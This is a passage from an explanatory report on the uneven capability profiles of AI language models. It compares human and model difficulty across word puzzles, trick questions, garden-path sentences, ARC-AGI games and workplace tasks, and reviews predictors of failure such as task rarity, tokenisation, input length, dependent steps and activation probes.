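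Moravec was comparing domains, while Karpathy's example is a failure on an easy item within a domain where the model is strong. This difference affects how well human difficulty predicts a model's failures. Suppose model A solves 90% of maths items and 40% of spatial ones, and in each domain fails only the items that people find hardest. Its profile is uneven, but its score in each domain and the human difficulty of each item would together predict every failure. Model B solves 65% of the items in both domains, so its profile looks flat, but human difficulty doesn't help predict its failures because they fall equally on easy and hard items.

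### Common words that models miss

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a clear case of language models failing on items that people find easy. They used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players form words of four or more letters from a set of seven and must include one particular letter. The newspaper publishes how many of 10,000 players found each word, so the human baseline is unusually large.

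On average, 83.4% of players found "loll" in the three puzzles that allowed it, while the models found it 1.7% of the time. For "data", the figures were 91.1% and 6.2%.

Those miss rates pool 39 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting and word limit. Thirty of them used Qwen3 models, and the best of these found only 23% of all the words, so they usually missed any given word. But weak models can't explain the miss rate for "loll", because the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also missed it almost every time, even though GPT-5-mini found 68% of all words at its best setting. The 39 configurations had 117 chances to find "loll", and a miss rate of 98.3% means they found it twice. The stronger models had 27 of those chances and missed at least 25, even if both finds were theirs.

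The instructions may explain some of the misses. The prompt asked for "only common American English words", which could lead a model to leave out "loll", "toon" or "nana", but this is a poor explanation for missing "data", "illicit" and "annotation". Tuck and Verma suspect that models are more likely to miss words with unusual letter patterns, such as doubled consonants, though they haven't tested this. Human players could also use the newspaper's hints, which probably raised their scores.

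Across all the words, human and model difficulty correlated at 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model, about the same as on the reading and maths exams described earlier. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini are small models from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may no longer miss these words.

### Questions with a trap

When asked whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) put 100 questions like this, in 20 categories, to eight Claude and GPT models, the newest from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% when it reasoned at length, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

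The category averages range from 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, like the one about the car, to 95% on questions about exponential growth. So a single "common sense" score would hide a 55-point difference.

Tang designed the questions so that an average adult would answer them within seconds, but never tested them on people. It's doubtful that an average adult could do this for the growth questions, which rely on the human tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Many people fail the classic puzzle of this kind, about lily pads that double in area every day. If people did badly on the growth questions, the models' order of difficulty would differ from the human one even more than Tang assumes.

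The category results are also uncertain because each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three, or 15 answers per model in each category. When Opus 4.6 reasoned at length, its accuracy on questions about the scope of a word fell by 20 percentage points, or three answers. Tang calls such drops an "overthinking paradox", but so few answers are weak evidence for one.

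Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt. Tang interprets these as shared blind spots, though mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher overall than GPT-4o. On questions with an unstated physical requirement, GPT-4o scored zero and Opus 4.6 scored 73%.

### Sentences that mislead readers

Tang picked questions that models were known to fail. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, instead chose seven sentence structures that psychologists knew to be hard for people. Four are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation that the end of the sentence rules out. For example, after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the question is whether the man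 hunted the deer, and the intended answer is no.

The study tested 31 models from five families. The table shows percentage accuracy for people and for GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The high-effort scores are the low-effort scores plus the reported gains.

| Example | Garden path? | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | yes | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
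| The complex houses married soldiers. | yes | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | no | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | yes | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | no | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | no | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | yes | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |

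At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the others. People had no such split, and did best on sentences like the one about the chef, where GPT-5 scored lower than on any of the three structures without a garden path. The Spearman correlation between the human and model difficulty rankings is about 0.68 for GPT-5 at low effort. Amouyal and colleagues report the highest correlation, 0.93, for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

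High reasoning effort nearly closed the gap, raising GPT-5's average on garden-path sentences to roughly 88%, against 93% on the rest. The model could evidently work out these sentences when it reasoned for longer, so the weakness was in its quick answers.

The human scores need careful reading because people and models were tested under different conditions. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence at once. People averaged 28.3%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, so a weak model can outscore them by guessing.

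At least one of the expected answers is also questionable. The expected answer to whether the policeman saw the lights is no, but a person who sees that the lights are off may well be looking at them.

### Visual puzzles and unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test reasoning while requiring as little learned knowledge as possible. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and five minutes on one from the second. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the first version's tasks. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

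ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. At release, the leading models scored below 1%, while the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game.

The table shows how quickly that changed. The scores are percentages that measure how efficiently a system completes levels compared with people. The standard set-up is the same for every company's model. A provider's adapter also lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The standard scores for Gemini, Claude and GPT-6.2 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

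| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Part of the original gap came from the test set-up. The Decoder reports that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the game cd82, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its older context was summarised. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies. For a comparison with people, though, OpenAI's settings seem more suitable, because people remember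 what they were thinking a move ago.

The human baseline also makes the gap look bigger than it was. Every game counts as "solvable" because at least two people beat it, but most attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Requiring only two successes can also let very hard games through by luck. If ten people try a game that each has a 10% chance of beating, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time.

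An online commenter, momom2, argues that this scoring guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything lower. That is a fair criticism of the "100%", but it doesn't explain why the models failed so early. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it, while the leading models got stuck after one level.

For the best systems, the gap has now reversed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Smaller models can still be very uneven. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

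The software around a model can make up for much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with a compressed open-source model on limited hardware. The agents tested guesses about each game and kept files of confirmed rules.

High ARC scores may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The Foundation noticed Gemini 3 using ARC's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, though the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the benchmark. It concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. Success on the first two versions may therefore not carry over to other visual tasks. This is less of a concern for the third version, whose private games were new to the models.

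At the start of 2026, the gap was wider on *BabyVision*, which tests more basic visual skills that children develop before language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro is a year older than Gemini 4, so the gap may have shrunk since then, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Two models can have the same overall score and differ a lot on a given kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Fable.

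No model met the human standard, the quality Epoch expects of an employee, on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. These were among the strongest public models at the time, so the gap remained in November 2026, at least in the judgement of one demanding employer.

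The result is another case of specialisation that Epoch's index misses. It doesn't establish that either model's abilities are more uneven than a person's, since two job applicants with equal exam results can also differ by 17 points at a particular job.

### Do human ability categories fit?

Psychologists have spent a century studying how people's abilities vary, and their models might describe AI profiles better than taxonomies of tasks do. The most influential is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines work by Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll and has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recognising a word's spelling. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, including reasoning with unfamiliar material, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed. The top layer is general ability, included because people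 who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

These categories come from factor analysis, which uses a few hidden variables to explain the correlations between many test scores. If people's scores on two vocabulary tests correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with their scores on puzzles, the analysis will put the vocabulary tests under one factor.

General ability doesn't make human profiles flat. On an IQ-type scale, where scores have a standard deviation of 15 across people, one person's scores on many different tests scatter around that person's own average by about

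15 × √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between tests, assuming it is the same for every pair. If r is 0.5, the scatter is about 11 points. Someone with an average of 100 would then score below 89 on roughly one test in six and above 111 on another one in six.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities to AI. It divided cognition into ten equally weighted areas and tested models with items adapted from human tests, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in maths and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, a profile that no healthy adult has.

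Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different list of ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It recommends giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, then locating each system within the human range for each ability. That would allow a direct comparison with the scatter in people's scores, which is not possible with BrainBench or an average ARC-AGI score.

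However, the categories may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues argue that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for AI but that "working memory" and "processing speed" give little information about it. Those last two are among the ten areas in *A Definition of AGI* and make up a fifth of its total score.

Another approach is to run factor analysis on AI results and see which categories emerge. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They found one strong general factor and a weaker one that combined knowledge with reading and writing, which the human account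 treats as a separate ability.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A pool of models ranging from tiny to huge will produce a strong general factor, because bigger models do better at almost everything. Specialities are easier to see among models of similar strength. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a general factor and a second factor that set Claude models apart as good at agent tasks and weak at vision and maths. Like IRT estimates, the factors depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included, as Zhou and colleagues warn.

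A general factor is compatible with jaggedness, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models and so can't detect a weakness they all share. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on maths and 5%, 10% and 15% on reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains both, even though all three models are far worse than people at reading clocks.

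Human categories describe some large gaps between domains, such as GPT-5's missing long-term memory, but they are too broad to describe failures within a domain. For example, GPT-5 had full marks in reading, which all seven sentence structures test, but at low effort it scored 32% on one structure and 100% on another.

### Is jaggedness an artefact?

A sceptic can reply that AI profiles look jagged only because we rank tasks by how hard they are for people. This is partly right, because correlation is symmetric. If Claude Haiku's results on word puzzles correlate with people's at only 0.42, then people's results match Haiku's equally poorly. Similarly, if we ranked tasks by how easily a pocket calculator does them, a person who can follow a joke but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers would look very jagged.

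So the term describes a mismatch, not necessarily a defect in the model. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to predict AI failure from human difficulty, because the mismatch is the same whether humans or models are treated as the norm.

The sceptic's case would be stronger if models had a stable order of difficulty of their own. Tuck and Verma found that puzzle difficulty correlated at 0.46 on average between models, slightly higher than any model's correlation with people. They caution that the between-model figure is for whole puzzles and the human comparison is for single words, and averaging over a puzzle removes noise. GPT-5's order also changed with its effort setting. The structure of the sentence about head injuries was its third easiest at low effort and its second hardest at high effort, though only a few points separated the hardest structures at high effort.

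The ARC Prize Foundation considers the term "jagged intelligence" imprecise because, in its view, models reason well wherever their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers. If that is right, the unevenness reflects their training and should be partly predictable.

The other sceptical reply is that researchers pick out striking failures. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, and someone builds a benchmark of "questions any child could answer" from the 50 it got wrong. The model will score close to zero on the benchmark, although it answers 95% of such questions correctly.

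This objection applies strongly to BrainBench, because Tang drew its categories from published lists of AI failures and from exploratory testing. Tuck and Verma highlight the ten most extreme words out of about 2,000. The Foundation also designs each new ARC-AGI version around what current AI still can't do, so the first scores are almost certain to be low.

But selection can't explain everything. Tuck and Verma's correlations cover every word in 58 consecutive daily puzzles. Amouyal and colleagues chose their sentences because people struggle with them, and Epoch took its tasks from ordinary work.

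Choosing questions that older models failed can also exaggerate progress. Mistakes by GPT-4o's generation of models filled many of those lists, so BrainBench probably made GPT-4o look worse than a random set of easy questions would have. Some of GPT-5.4's 31-point lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from how Tang chose the questions rather than from better common sense.

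## Which features of tasks and models predict failure without reference to people?

AI systems' abilities look uneven partly because researchers rank tasks by how hard people find them. Researchers could instead use how a language model is built and trained to predict which tasks it will do badly. The main candidate predictors are how common a task and its answer are in text, how the model splits words into pieces, how long the input is, and how many steps depend on one another. Before a model answers, researchers can also look inside it for signs that it will fail.

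Most of these features predict some failures that a taxonomy would miss. But their effects change between model generations, and researchers have rarely compared the features with a taxonomy on the same items.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in internet text, a process called autoregression. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should affect a model's errors even on tasks unrelated to prediction. They expected models to do worse when a task is rare in text or the correct answer is an improbable string of words, with a weaker effect when the input is improbable.

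Shift ciphers show the effect of task rarity. You encode a message by moving each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and decode it by moving each letter back. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The procedure is the same for every shift, and Bloom's taxonomy would class every version as "apply".

Three cipher shifts are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the obvious teaching example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2.

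If half of a set of messages used a shift of 13 and half a shift of 2, knowing the shift would predict GPT-4's successes with an AUROC of about 0.81, while knowing the Bloom level would give 0.5. Although a shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

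The effect of improbable answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how common the answer is as text, and P(input | output) is how well it fits the coded message. Only one answer fits the message, so P(output) matters only because the model's estimate of fit is imperfect.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote that some people's names were "changed" for security reasons, when the correct word was "chanted". Suppose the model treats the message as 100 times more likely to stand for "chanted" than "changed", but the sentence with "changed" is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text. The odds then favour "changed" by 10 to 1.

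GPT-4's accuracy at decoding text with a shift of 13 fell from 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was a jumble of words. GPT-4o makes the same error in an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it got the second string right but gave the first as "ranker" instead of "rakibo", which isn't a word. People also use context to guess words, so they might find jumbled sentences harder to decode as well. But a person who can shift letters by one or three places can probably shift them by two.

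GPT-4 sorted words less accurately when the requested order was rarer in web text. It put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. A general difficulty with sorting backwards would have lowered the score for descending order too.

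The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models. Claude 3 did well on some rare cipher shifts, but it still did best near the common shift of 13. Input probability had little effect on most tasks, but it did affect how well models recalled public figures' birthdays, which they can't work out from the name.

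### What changed with reasoning models

The same group then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests, partly because o1 got nearly everything right. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also used far more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on some rare tasks than on the common versions. For example, it was almost perfectly accurate at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far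 more tokens for the second letters.

Newer models still have trouble in unfamiliar settings. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four other models on 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but the best score in the obscure languages was 11%, even when a model could run its program and revise it up to five times.

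The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so rarity isn't the only explanation for the failures. A Whitespace program, for instance, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Across the five languages, the Spearman correlation between the number of public GitHub projects and the best score is only 0.1. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet no model solved any problems in Whitespace, and the best score of all was in Befunge-98. Five languages are too few to establish much, but the number of projects clearly isn't enough to predict accuracy.

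The same experiment also offers some support for human grading. Before testing any model, experts sorted the problems into four tiers by the complexity of the algorithm required. The best models solved every Python problem, so there were no failures for the tiers to predict. In Befunge-98, all nine of GPT-5.4's successes were among the 20 easiest problems, so the tier predicts success with an AUROC of about 0.92. Human judgements of complexity may therefore be much more useful for predicting failure in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones.

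Rare words can also make models less accurate. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), six models judged whether sentences were grammatical. On one type of passive sentence, their average accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with very rare ones. This was one of the larger drops, so it isn't typical of grammar in general.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number before the model receives it. If "strawberry" becomes two tokens, "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers that don't show the letters. It can reliably count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled.

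Models learn a lot about spelling. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model spelled 94% of tokens correctly, with more errors towards the end of a token. Models have difficulty when they have to use those spellings in another task.

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested whether tokenisation predicts which words cause errors. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to count letters in a word or find a letter's position. For counting a given letter, the number of tokens had an average correlation of only −0.05 with correctness. Word length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter appeared (−0.31) were better predictors.

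Tokenisation mattered more when models had to find a letter's position. They made more errors when the letter was inside a long token, with an average correlation of −0.23. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, token length was the strongest predictor of whether it could find where a letter first appears, but the correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. Tokenisation helps explain why spelling tasks are hard for models as a group, and may contribute to the words they missed in the Spelling Bee puzzles, but it is much less useful for predicting which spelling questions a model will fail.

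Written reasoning removes much of the problem, because a model can spell a word out and then work on the separate letters. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to reconstruct a text from a record of keystrokes. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 got none right, while GPT-5 got 100% and DeepSeek-R1 got 94%. But R1 used about 100 times as many tokens as V3 on the keystroke tasks. GPT-5 still gave exactly the right answer on only 40% of cipher tasks, though its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text.

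By September 2026, simple letter counting was close to solved. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered five counting questions 100 times each, with 80% accuracy without reasoning and 99% with it. Two Claude models were always right in both conditions. Five questions can't represent spelling tasks in general, but a predictor based on GPT-4's spelling errors would now be badly out of date.

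### Long inputs and distracting material

A model decides which parts of its input to use through attention, which gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose the token containing the needed fact scores 5 and all the others score 0. With 100 other tokens, the needed one gets about 60% of the weight. With 10,000, it gets about 1.5%. Distracting material can also reduce this weight in a short input. If one of the 100 other tokens is a false lead that also scores 5, the weight on the needed token drops from about 60% to 37%.

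This is a reason to expect trouble with long inputs, but it doesn't show how much to expect, because real models have many sets of attention weights in each layer and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores.

The effect of length is hard to isolate because other features usually change with it. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which models replace words in a text according to a list of rules. Texts with more distinct words at first seemed easier, because a text of fixed length that uses more distinct words repeats each one less often.

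The researchers then described each task by its length, the density of replacements and the number of rules. These features predicted results better than the original ones for combinations of settings that the researchers had left out when fitting the model, but the original features gave clearer estimates of each separate effect. The best measures for forecasting failures may therefore differ from the best ones for explaining them. The new combinations all came from the same kind of task, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would work for summarising a long report or searching a legal file.

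### Steps that depend on each other

A model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token it produces, so a long chain of steps may not fit if it has to answer immediately. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. But the model can make a mistake at every written step, so the risk builds up over a long task, as in Ord's half-life model.

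Some 2026 models still do poorly on long chains. Sharma and Chopra cite a test by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which models had to decide whether a mathematical function is convex. Leading models' scores fell from about 1.0, which is perfect, for functions with two nested layers to about 0.2 for functions with 100.

The effect of extra steps can depend on how familiar the content is. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares questions about ordinary database tables with questions about tables whose facts have been changed to contradict what models learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to read one cell. With the altered facts, it did 10 points worse on questions that required combining tables and 19 points worse on those that required the longest reasoning. A predictor that only adds a penalty for steps to a penalty for unfamiliar facts would miss this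 pattern.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of dependent steps is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues attributed the results mainly to the length of the puzzles.

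On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles but only delayed the collapse on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which reasoning models collapsed, those models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

The number of moves required predicted failure poorly across puzzles. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 31 moves. But it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11, making its first error after about four. In that puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival's agent unless their own is present. If Claude got each move right 99% of the time, it should have solved River Crossing more often (90% of the time) than the Tower of Hanoi (73%).

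Even within the Tower of Hanoi, Claude could make about 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before the 50th move with 12 discs. So its risk of error per move can't have been constant.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this another effect of task frequency, but they didn't measure how rare. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers a different explanation, that a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require the solver to search among many options. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the small River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. That reply is weak if the model solves the Tower of Hanoi by applying a known rule instead of searching.

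Critics also objected to the scoring. A 15-disc solution has 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000-token limit. Apple's revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs. But the limit can't explain failures with eight discs, where the full solution has 255 moves and the first error typically came around the 40th.

Another objection was that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, there is no solution, so a model shouldn't be marked wrong for failing to find one. The revised paper drops these puzzles too. Its main result for River Crossing doesn't depend on them, because models were already failing at three pairs.

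The *Comment* also reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could nearly always write a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the training data probably includes such programs, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps. When they gave models the algorithm, accuracy didn't improve.

Both sides can be right, because writing a rule down is a different task from applying it hundreds of times without error. Predictions of failure should therefore count the steps a model must carry out itself, not all the steps in the problem. That number depends on the form of the answer and on whether the model can run code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which their accuracy collapsed are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

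### Signals inside the model

A different approach is to predict failure from the model's own activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer, then trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the answer would be right.

The next table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. The last three columns show AUROCs averaged over three sets of maths questions. The word-based predictor makes its predictions based on which words appear in the question.

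| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Word-based predictor | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beats the plain features at every effort level, but it gets worse as the model reasons for longer, plausibly because more of the reasoning happens after the activations are recorded. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the lost information may still be present in a more complex form. The high-effort figures are noisy, however, because one of the three sets has only 30 questions, and the model got about two of them wrong.

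The study also compared how difficult the same competition maths questions were for the model and for the thousands of students who had taken them. Probes predicted difficulty for students much better than they predicted how often the model succeeded, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.40 at high effort. Part of the gap is probably measurement error, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per question.

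Even so, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' results did, at all three levels of effort. The gap between human and model difficulty also grew with effort. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on questions that students found hard, including many it could reliably solve.

An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probed 60 models for both human and model difficulty. But it took the human difficulties from competition questions and the model difficulties from school word problems, so it couldn't compare the two on the same items.

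Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each question to the model with the best balance of cost and expected success. On one maths benchmark, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort and cost about 70% less.

It is less certain whether a probe works on new kinds of tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested theirs on new questions but didn't try a maths probe on programming. They cite Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), who looked for a general pattern of activations that distinguishes questions a model will get right. This pattern predicted success well on factual questions but reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school maths problems.

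Users can ask a model how confident it is without access to its activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models, when asked directly, could predict fairly well whether they were right. The difficulty ratings that Li and colleagues collected for the four human exams were much less informative, but those models were rating how hard the questions would be for students. Neither result shows how well a 2026 model's confidence would predict its failures on an unfamiliar benchmark.

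### How the candidates compare

The table applies the three tests of prediction set out at the start.

| Predictor | Trend | Forecasts for new items | Improvement over plain features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of task or answer | strong in controlled tests, unclear across the five obscure languages | little tested | yes for ciphers, where the procedure is the same |
| Tokenisation | weak for counting, modest for finding positions | little tested | little for counting, where word length predicts better |
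| Length and number of rules | depends on what else changes | works for new settings of the same task | these are plain features themselves |
| Dependent steps | usually clear within a puzzle, unreliable between puzzles | little tested | unclear, because length rises with the number of steps |
| Activations | no fixed scale to test | good on the same subject, uncertain on others | yes, by 0.06 to 0.10 in AUROC for GPT-OSS |

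Only the activation probes have a strong record of predicting results on individual new items, but they explain the least. A probe can be used to predict that a model will probably fail a question, but not to tell whether the cause is a rare fact, a long calculation or something else.

Few studies compare these predictors with a human taxonomy. The cipher experiments keep the type of thinking constant, so they show that accuracy can vary widely within one Bloom level, but they don't test whether levels matter elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested Bloom's levels, atypicality and text-based assessors on the same items. On new benchmarks, Bloom's levels predicted less accurately than atypicality combined with volume and the guessing score, and the gap was wider against the assessor that read the full text. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their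 probes with students' results, not with a taxonomy. Classifying those competition questions by Bloom or Webb level would be an easy way to fill this gap.

The predictors also differ in how much work they require for each new model. Researchers can count a task's steps, or how often it appears in public text, once and use the result for every model. They have to remeasure token lengths whenever the tokeniser changes, and must retrain a probe for every model, and probably for every level of reasoning effort, because its weights apply to one model's activations.

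The same task frequency in training text may predict failure for one model and success for a larger one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which examples of unusual tasks, such as a special kind of addition, were inserted into models' training text at a chosen rate. Larger models learned the rare tasks and smaller ones didn't, although the tasks appeared equally often in their training text.

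## Should capability evaluations use difficulty scales built for AI?

Governments and companies test AI models to decide whether to release them and which dangers to prepare for, and to estimate which jobs may change. They can't test every task that matters, so they need a scale of difficulty to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't tried. Some people prefer scales that describe difficulty in human terms, because officials understand them. Others want tests designed for AI, and a third group wants general scales that suit any kind of mind.

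### Grades that refer to people

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales for AI, based on human abilities such as language and social interaction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built the scales for policy makers. Each has five levels, from problems that computers have already solved, such as web search, to matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD placed the AI systems of November 2024 between levels 2 and 3.

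The OECD argues that benchmark scores alone mean little to people outside the field, and that because human abilities are "relatively fixed over time", the scales should stay informative as AI improves. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares the ratings with what occupations require, and finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of jobs made up of routine information processing and administrative work.

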